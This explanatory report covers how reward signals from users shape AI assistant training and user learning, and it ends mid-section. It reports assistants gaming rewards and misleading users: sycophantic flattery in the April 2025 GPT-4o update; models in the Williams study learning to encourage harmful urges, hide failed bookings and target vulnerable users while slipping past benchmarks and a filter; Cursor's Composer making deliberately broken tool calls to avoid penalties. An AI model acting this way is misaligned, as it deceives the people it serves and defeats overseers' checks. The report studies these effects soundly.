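# How reward signals in assistant training shape user behaviour and learning over time

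## What rewards pass between a user and an assistant?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, and hundreds of millions of people use them and similar programs for homework, office work, programming, advice and companionship. Each runs on a large language model, which produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights during training, and they stay fixed while people use the product.

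Both the assistant and its user learn over time. The assistant changes when its developer retrains it, partly on evidence of what people liked. The user forms habits and beliefs about what the assistant is good for, and gains or loses skill at the work they bring to it. Researchers use the word "reward" for what drives both kinds of change, but in different senses. An assistant's reward signal is a number that the training procedure uses as a measure of how good an output was, and the procedure does not require the model to enjoy anything. A person's reward is something they find good and will act to get again.

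### How developers train an assistant on rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only this initial training, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

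Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard recipe, which dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, developers first train the model on good question-and-answer pairs until it reliably answers questions. They then collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. In each round of training that follows, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

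Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns their choices into scores. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used it to train the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

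When a reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made, and the model can then score answers that nobody has rated.

A reward model's scores are estimates of how people will respond, and hard training can raise the scores without improving people's actual responses. Nie and colleagues found this with the twelfth version of their model. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50–65% typical of successful versions. In the live test, however, use per active user was 2.9% lower.

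Developers rarely rely on one signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several questions behind the rewards for ChatGPT, among them whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the result. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval

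*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training Meta's assistant with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for approval, measured as the predicted chance that a user would attach a heart emoji. The researchers trained each objective on its own prompts, so the weights set how strongly each objective influenced training, and no single answer received all three scores. An invented example that does add up all three scores shows how the approval weight can change which answer is rewarded more. Answer A scores 0.8 on helpfulness, 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on approval, while answer B scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. With no weight on approval, A wins by 0.83 to 0.76, and at a weight of 0.1 it still wins, by 0.85 to 0.82. At 0.3, B wins by 0.94 to 0.89, so training favours the less helpful answer.

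For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Lambert describes this "verifiable" kind of reward as the newest branch of the field.

### What users send back

Many of the human judgements come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. The rest are user feedback, the reactions of people using the finished product.

| Feedback | What the product records | What else could produce it |
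|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click on one answer | Agreement with the conclusion; annoyance at a proper refusal |
| Heart or other emoji | A warmer click | A friendly goodbye |
| Choice between two answers | Which one the user picked | Length or layout |
| Edit, or request for a new answer | What the user changed or rejected | A change of mind |
| Next message | Whether the user went on, and in what tone | A problem that remains unsolved |
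| Return visit | Activity on later days | Habit, or a deadline |
| Mouse movement | Where on the answer the pointer rested | Slow reading of a confusing passage |

Users rarely click feedback buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who leave a thumbs up or down, and Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages. Researchers therefore look for signals that users give unintentionally, such as the pointer's position or the wording of a follow-up. The results are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mined two large collections of conversations for follow-ups that contained feedback. Training on the content of those follow-ups helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Nie and colleagues tried to predict a range of reactions but kept only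 two, whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up. They used these predictions only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were.

### How people learn from consequences

In the late nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike watched cats work their way out of puzzle boxes and proposed the law of effect: animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop those that lead to unpleasant ones. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the research that followed. A crucial step was Leon Kamin's finding that once a rat fully expects an outcome after one cue, it learns almost nothing about a second cue added to the first. Learning therefore requires more than pairing a cue with a reward. The outcome must also differ from what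 the animal expected, a difference psychologists call the reward prediction error.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule of the 1970s puts this into arithmetic. In its plainest form,

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a student expects nothing of an assistant (0), each solved problem counts as 1, and α is 0.3. Her expectation climbs to 0.3 after one success, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. By the eleventh success the prediction error is down to 0.03 and she has almost nothing left to learn from it. A failure at that point would be a large surprise.

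Computer scientists extended the same rule to events that unfold over time with temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Much of machine reinforcement learning grew from it. Neuroscientists then found the same pattern in macaques, where 55–80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more for an unexpected reward, held steady for an expected one and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later work has complicated this account. Many dopamine neurons behave differently, and *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) reviews theories that give dopamine a role in learning unrelated to reward. The behavioural rule is better supported than any one account of dopamine.

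Approval from other people seems to work as a reward too. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested for reward learning in over a million posts. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) then fitted seven models to the posting records of 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting model combined reward learning with habit. In the reward-learning part, users post again sooner after a post that gets more Likes than their earlier ones. Users who posted more showed more signs of habit. These Likes came from people, and praise from a machine may have a weaker effect.

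A consequence can act as a reward, but it can also change what someone knows. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Social is special* with the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way. If the praise had been only a reward, his style would be expected to drift back once it stopped, just as a forager abandons a path that no longer leads to honey. Allen took the praise as information about good writing. This is a theoretical argument from an everyday case, and Allen's persistence alone cannot show which kind of learning took place, because habits can also continue after rewards stop.

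People who give feedback seem to intend it as a message. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had participants train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep off the garden. Participants tended to reward each correct step. This feedback teaches the route to a dog that reads rewards as signals, but a dog that simply maximises rewards does better by endlessly walking forward for a treat, going back, and walking forward again. RLHF also maximises reward. A user who clicks thumbs up probably means "yes, like that", but the training procedure treats the click as a quantity to increase.

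### What the assistant gives the user

The most obvious reward an assistant gives a user is a solved task. A worked solution to a homework problem also shows the method, but a student can use the answer without learning it. Praise is pleasant, but users can learn about the quality of their work from it only if worse work would have received less praise. Similarly, they can learn from an assistant's agreement to the extent that it would have disagreed if they were wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with, flatters or validates people more than the facts warrant.

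Company is also a reward, and a strong one judging by where users leave heart reactions. Han and colleagues found that these clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. When they trained the assistant to earn more hearts, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Surprise is another reward. An answer that is better than the user expected is, by definition, a positive prediction error. Because answers vary in quality, good ones arrive irregularly, and the pattern in which they arrive, called the reinforcement schedule, has its own effects.

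### Approval, engagement, reliance and competence

A user's behaviour might reveal four things that are easily confused. *Approval* is how much users like an answer when they judge it. *Engagement* is how much they use the product. *Reliance* is how much they act on the assistant's output or hand work to it, and it becomes over-reliance when the output is wrong or when the aim was to practise. *Competence* here means how well they do the task without the assistant.

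Approval and engagement are somewhat linked. Among new users of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the percentage of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and hearts often mark the end of a conversation. Approval can also rise while usefulness falls. When training gave hearts the highest weight, the heart rate rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

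Nie and colleagues measure the breadth of engagement, which is the share of periods in a test week in which the average user turns up, and its depth, which is the amount of use among those who turn up. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but counts daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are a reasonable sign, but they don't distinguish a student who comes back because she is learning from one who can no longer manage alone.

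Ruth, an invented student, has algebra homework most evenings and a test on Friday that she must take without her phone. On Monday she asks the assistant for a hint on her factorising homework, and it asks her which two numbers multiply to twelve and add to seven. They continue this way for thirty messages. She finds it tiresome and clicks thumbs down, but by the end she can factorise. Her engagement was high, her approval was low, and her reliance on the assistant was modest.

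On Tuesday, a student has basketball and a worksheet on completing the square. She pastes all ten questions into the assistant, copies the ten correct answers and clicks thumbs up. She now relies on the assistant almost entirely, has sent it only two messages, and has practised nothing. On Wednesday she does the same with a second sheet on the same topic. One answer has a sign error, but it looks as good as the others, so she copies it too and adds a heart.

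A student has no homework on Thursday. She spends an hour telling the assistant how much she dreads her test and comes away calmer, so her engagement peaks on an evening when she does no algebra. On Friday's test, she gets the factorising questions right and leaves the ones on completing the square blank. That night she opens the assistant again to start a history essay, and the product logs a return visit.

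The only evening that looks bad in the company's records is Monday, when the student learned something. The logs hold her clicks, messages and visits. An analyst could guess from the pasted questions how much she relies on the assistant, but the company never sees her test paper. A good rating could easily reflect learning too, if a student gives a thumbs up to a clear explanation because she has just understood it. Experiments are needed to find out how often each happens.

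### Two loops at different speeds

A user's thumbs down doesn't immediately change the assistant's weights, which change only when the developer ships a new version. Until then, the assistant can still adapt to the conversation so far, and some products keep notes about each user. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Nie and colleagues released eight versions of their own model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. To test each version, they typically gave the new model to a random tenth of traffic and the old one to another tenth, then compared the two groups after a week. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

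One person's click has a negligible effect in this loop because both the training data and the measured results are aggregates. Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on a million examples, and hearts then rose 28%, from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages.

Ruth learns from a handful of her own outcomes, which can change what she does the next evening. She also sees her test mark, which the developer does not. But the mark arrives days after the copying that helped cause it, whereas the finished homework arrived in seconds. The developer has a similar difficulty with slow consequences. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model than immediate reactions. Ruth and the developer are therefore both better placed to learn from quick results than from changes in skill, which usually builds slowly.

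Usage data connects the loops. For each new version, Nie and colleagues rebuilt part of the training set from the latest user conversations. If enough students began pasting in whole worksheets, the next model's training data would contain more of these requests, along with the answers the reward model expected people to like. A habit shared by millions of users can change the model's weights in this way, unlike one person's habit. User feedback can also affect which model a company releases. Before a launch, OpenAI runs small trials that compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so users' reactions can decide which candidate model is released even if none of its reward signals came from users.

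## What do users' ratings teach the assistant?

Before a thumbs up can affect an assistant, the developer has to turn it into a reward signal. One way is to train a model to predict ratings, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method from 2024, works without a predictor and adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers similar to those users liked or disliked more or less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, which suits a deployed product, where people usually see one answer at a time. Other developers use behaviour as the reward, such as whether a programmer keeps the code that an assistant wrote.

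All of these methods train the assistant to produce whatever users reward at the moment they react. For example, someone who rates a recipe before cooking it can judge only whether it looks good. Training on ratings improves the assistant when the better answer is also the more pleasing one, but can make it worse when the two differ.

### When does the flattering answer win?

Suppose Ruth asks for an opinion on a draft of her history essay. An honest answer points out that her second paragraph has no evidence, and a flattering answer tells her that the essay is ready to hand in. The honest answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. The flattering answer has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the weight and quality carries the rest, the rewards are

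honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

When approval has a fifth of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. The answers tie at 0.7 when approval has one third, and beyond that the flattering answer wins. In general,

tipping point = quality gap / (quality gap + approval gap)

which here is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4). If the honest answer were better by only 0.05, the flattering one would win as soon as approval carried more than a ninth of the weight. Even a small approval weight can therefore decide between answers of nearly equal quality.

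A developer can also pass the tipping point without giving approval a larger weight. Suppose quality starts with a weight of 0.8 and approval with 0.2, so the honest answer wins. If other changes to the training reduce the influence of the quality signal to 0.3, approval makes up 0.2 of the total 0.5, or 40%, and the flattering answer wins.

In Meta's live product, Han and colleagues found that their lower approval weight raised hearts by 9.7%, about a third of the rise at the higher weight. Only the model with the higher weight showed visible reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

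### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this likely amplified the shift. Memory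 had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

This explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which approval determines the outcome when the quality signal is weaker. But OpenAI didn't publish the weights or say what happened when it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. Its account makes it plausible that the signal contributed, but doesn't show how much.

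OpenAI's standard tests before launch gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

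The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both largely measured users' immediate reactions. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will tend to do well on any such test.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

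In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

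### Why preference training can increase agreement

The GPT-4o update changed too many things to isolate the effect of ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use mathematics to study when preference training makes a model agree with more false claims.

They start with a model that hasn't yet had this training. If a user asserts something false, some of the model's possible answers agree and others correct the mistake. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

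new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time before training, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 64%, and β = 2 raises it to 83%. If corrections score 1 and agreeing answers 0, training with β = 1 cuts agreement to 20%. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A more accurate model that starts out agreeing only 2% of the time rises to just 5% with β = 1, even when agreeing answers score 1 and corrections 0.

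So training strengthens a preference that the reward already contains and that comes from the raters. The effect depends on how raters choose when one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues convert each of these choices into the log-odds of preferring the answer that agrees, using the same scale as the Bradley–Terry model's scores, and take the average. If training is light and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that agreement will increase.

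This differs from a majority vote because a few very good corrections in the data can outweigh many slightly dull ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. Against nine of the corrections, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, which gives log-odds of +0.2 each time. The tenth correction is excellent, and only 10% prefer the agreeing answer to it, which gives −2.2. The total is −0.4, so the reward is higher for correction on average, even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons.

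Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

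They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, using more answers to imitate stronger training. As the number of answers grew, the chosen ones became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

These results support the mechanism, although the formulas assume unlimited rating data and perfect training. The reward models also favoured the correction on most prompts, so preference training doesn't push everything towards agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a preprint, argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a choice between two answers loses too much of the rater's reasoning to separate "better" from "more agreeable". Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports the point about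 quantity, because a bias in the raters survives with unlimited data, but it gives less support to the idea that the bias is unavoidable.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, but they didn't test this. The conjecture would apply to almost everyone who clicks thumbs up or down in a product, including Ruth, who is asking about her own essay.

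### Training on simulated users

A user's messages also contain many clues about who is rating the assistant, whereas an assistant in training has no information about the particular paid annotator who will score its answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to use such clues.

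The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, in four settings. In each round, the assistant talked to new users simulated by language models, and another model took the user's point of view and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant on these with KTO, then began another round with the updated model.

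| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about an urge, such as drinking or theft | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying online bingo | Advice that led the user to try it, because the experience was then pleasant | Leave out the drawbacks |
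| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion weights.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with an addiction. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it supported their urges. The other users, whose notes described them as independent, gave high ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the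 groups differently earns the most reward because they rate different advice highly.

The assistant could use a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the only clue to which group a user belonged to was their favourite colour, and the assistant learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they replied. It made many mistakes, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

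Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users matched the original model's scores. A test that samples ordinary prompts is unlikely to include prompts from the few users who trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix examples from safety datasets into each round of training. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data. They did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

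The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and removed any it judged harmful. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The ratings still rewarded keeping quiet about the error, so the assistant learned a way of doing so that the filter didn't recognise.

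The experiments can't show how often this would happen with real users, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked. Real travellers would eventually find out that they had no ticket, and they might complain or leave. The ratings were also the only reward in the main experiments, as if all the weight in Ruth's example were on approval, whereas companies usually combine several signals. Williams and colleagues claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and that a small minority of users is enough to produce it. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters on lower-stakes tasks.

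### What complaints reveal

Users also know things that a paid rater reading the same answer would have to guess. Ruth might know that her teacher asked for two sources in every paragraph, and a programmer can run the code and see it crash. This is the main argument for using feedback from users, and OpenAI makes a version of it when it says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such feedback helps. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant errors in them. In one example, it changed a command to delete inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then asked that model and a smaller one to improve the answers, with and without a comment like one a user might make. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the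 comment and 86.3% without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

Automated judges often failed to detect the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases from the real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which answer was better. It chose that answer 34% of the time when the larger model had written the answers, and 54% of the time when the smaller one had.

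This could explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results with user feedback. They also rewrote answers based on users' complaints and scored them with a reward model. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint, the rewritten answers beat answers written from scratch only 19% of the time. When it was given the complaint, the rewritten answers won 48% of the time, so even then the feedback gave no advantage.

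There are two reasons to be cautious about the more optimistic study. A language model also decided whether each error was fixed, and its decisions on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared users' feedback with language models' judgements, so their study doesn't directly show that users catch failures paid raters miss, though that is a reasonable inference.

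A lot of feedback isn't useful for general training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter that kept only 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan.

Praise can also be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues studied conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and found that many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue. When the researchers used KTO to train the Vicuna model on the praise and criticism in these conversations, its score on a set of difficult questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved slightly on the same questions and more on an easier set.

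Maximising thumbs-up ratings is riskier than acting on specific complaints, because a thumbs up shows only that the user was pleased, while a complaint that describes what went wrong gives the developer something to fix and check.

### Products that retrain every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has made user reactions a routine part of training. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

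0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor could release a new version and gather data for the next step in one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If it had about as many chances to make a suggestion as before, users accepted roughly the same number in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. Training on user reactions made the product less intrusive, but this depended on penalizing rejected suggestions, which a signal that counts only hearts or visits doesn't do.

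*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, checks the new version on its own tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error.

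Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Because a discarded example couldn't receive a negative reward, the model learned to make broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. As with Tab, the model could safely get a reward of zero by doing nothing, but a user who has asked for a change needs the model to attempt it. Jackson and colleagues counted the broken requests as failures and changed the reward for edits.

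They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to finish a job notice when it isn't done. They add that this requires a reward that captures what users want. The argument is fairly strong for code, which users can run, but weaker for praise of an essay or support for a bad decision, where the user may be pleased and never find out that anything was wrong. The early testers of the April GPT-4o update were also real users, and they seemed to like it.

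### Ratings change as the assistant improves

People can rate the same answer differently at different times. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments in which people's numerical feedback to a learning agent depended on how the agent was currently behaving as well as on the action they were rating. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains that the researchers showed this by letting people watch good, average or bad behaviour and tracking their feedback. It also describes a common way of teaching, in which trainers praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it once the learner can do better.

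Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback, because a learner's "policy" is its current way of choosing actions. Feedback of this kind resembles a quantity known as the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's current actions

An answer worth 0.6 has an advantage of +0.2 for an assistant that averages 0.4, and −0.2 for one that averages 0.8. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER, an older method, assumes people rate an action the same way however well the learner is doing. The 2017 paper introduced COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage. The researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours.

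For a chatbot, this means old ratings can mislead. If users gave a thumbs up last year to an answer that was good for its time, training on that rating now could pull a better assistant back towards that level. Users accustomed to warm praise might also mark down a plain answer they would once have liked. Both are predictions from work with robots and other agents. Trainers in those experiments watched one learner closely, whereas someone who glances at a single chatbot answer may have only a vague sense of what the assistant usually does.

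Side-by-side choices avoid part of the problem because the user compares two answers with each other. Fresh ratings also help. Jain attributes Cursor's short cycles to the mathematics of its training method, which works only with suggestions from the model it is updating. Short cycles also mean that users react to an assistant much like the one that will learn from their reactions.

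## What do people learn from an assistant's praise, agreement and corrections?

When a user asks an assistant about their own writing, the answer they rate is also feedback on that writing. If the assistant tells Ruth that her history essay is ready to hand in, she might believe that her second paragraph is fine even though it has no evidence. She might also become more confident than her work justifies, or start taking every draft to the assistant because it praises them. Each of these effects can happen without the others. A student can enjoy the praise and return for it without believing it, so an experiment that finds one effect gives little evidence of the others.

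### What earlier research on feedback found

In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined the results of about 600 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical performer above about 66% of the people without feedback. But in more than a third of the comparisons, it made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works best when it directs attention to the task, and less well as it draws attention to the self. If so, a comment like "your second paragraph needs a source" should help a writer more than "you're a gifted writer".

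The amount of feedback may matter too. According to the guidance hypothesis, which researchers on motor learning proposed in the 1980s, constant feedback improves performance during practice but can weaken it once the feedback stops. A golfer whose coach points out the error after every putt may come to rely on those corrections and pay little attention to how the stroke felt. Later meta-analyses, including one by McKay and colleagues in 2022, have questioned whether giving feedback less often helps people learn. The hypothesis is therefore a shaky basis for predicting what happens to someone who gets comments on every draft, and findings about motor skills may not apply to writing.

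### How much can praise tell a user?

Suppose half of Ruth's drafts are good. Her teacher praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones, so when the teacher praises a draft, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 80%. If an assistant praises 95% of the good drafts and 90% of the weak ones, its praise raises the chance only to 51%. If Ruth takes the assistant's praise as seriously as her teacher's, she will be 80% sure that a draft it praises is good, when the chance is only 51%.

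An assistant's praise can also depend on what the user says about the work. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. When the user said "I really like" the work, the feedback was more positive than it was without the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. When the user said they disliked it, the figure was 2.2%. If the remark had made no difference, both figures would be near 50%. Telling the model to put accuracy first lowered the first figure to 65.2%, so its praise still partly reflected the user's own opinion.

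Naveed and Fain did not detect the worse revisions that less informative feedback should produce. They had 198 people write two emails, one of them a complaint to a shop, and revise each after at least two rounds of comments from an assistant. Some people used the ordinary assistant, and others used a version instructed to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, or to agree even against the facts. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality hardly differed between versions. People with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others.

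The emails were easy to write, so even good criticism could help only a little. Another limitation is that a language model graded the emails. Everyone revised with the comments in front of them, so the scores don't measure who would write a better email next time without help.

### Can agreement leave people with mistaken beliefs?

An assistant that gives in to a user's mistake could pass on a falsehood. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press GPT-5.4-mini to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The ordinary version ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, while the most sycophantic version did so only 8.7% of the time. No real person read those answers, so we don't know how many of the errors people would have gone on believing.

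An assistant can also mislead someone using only true statements. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a puzzle from 1960, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them.

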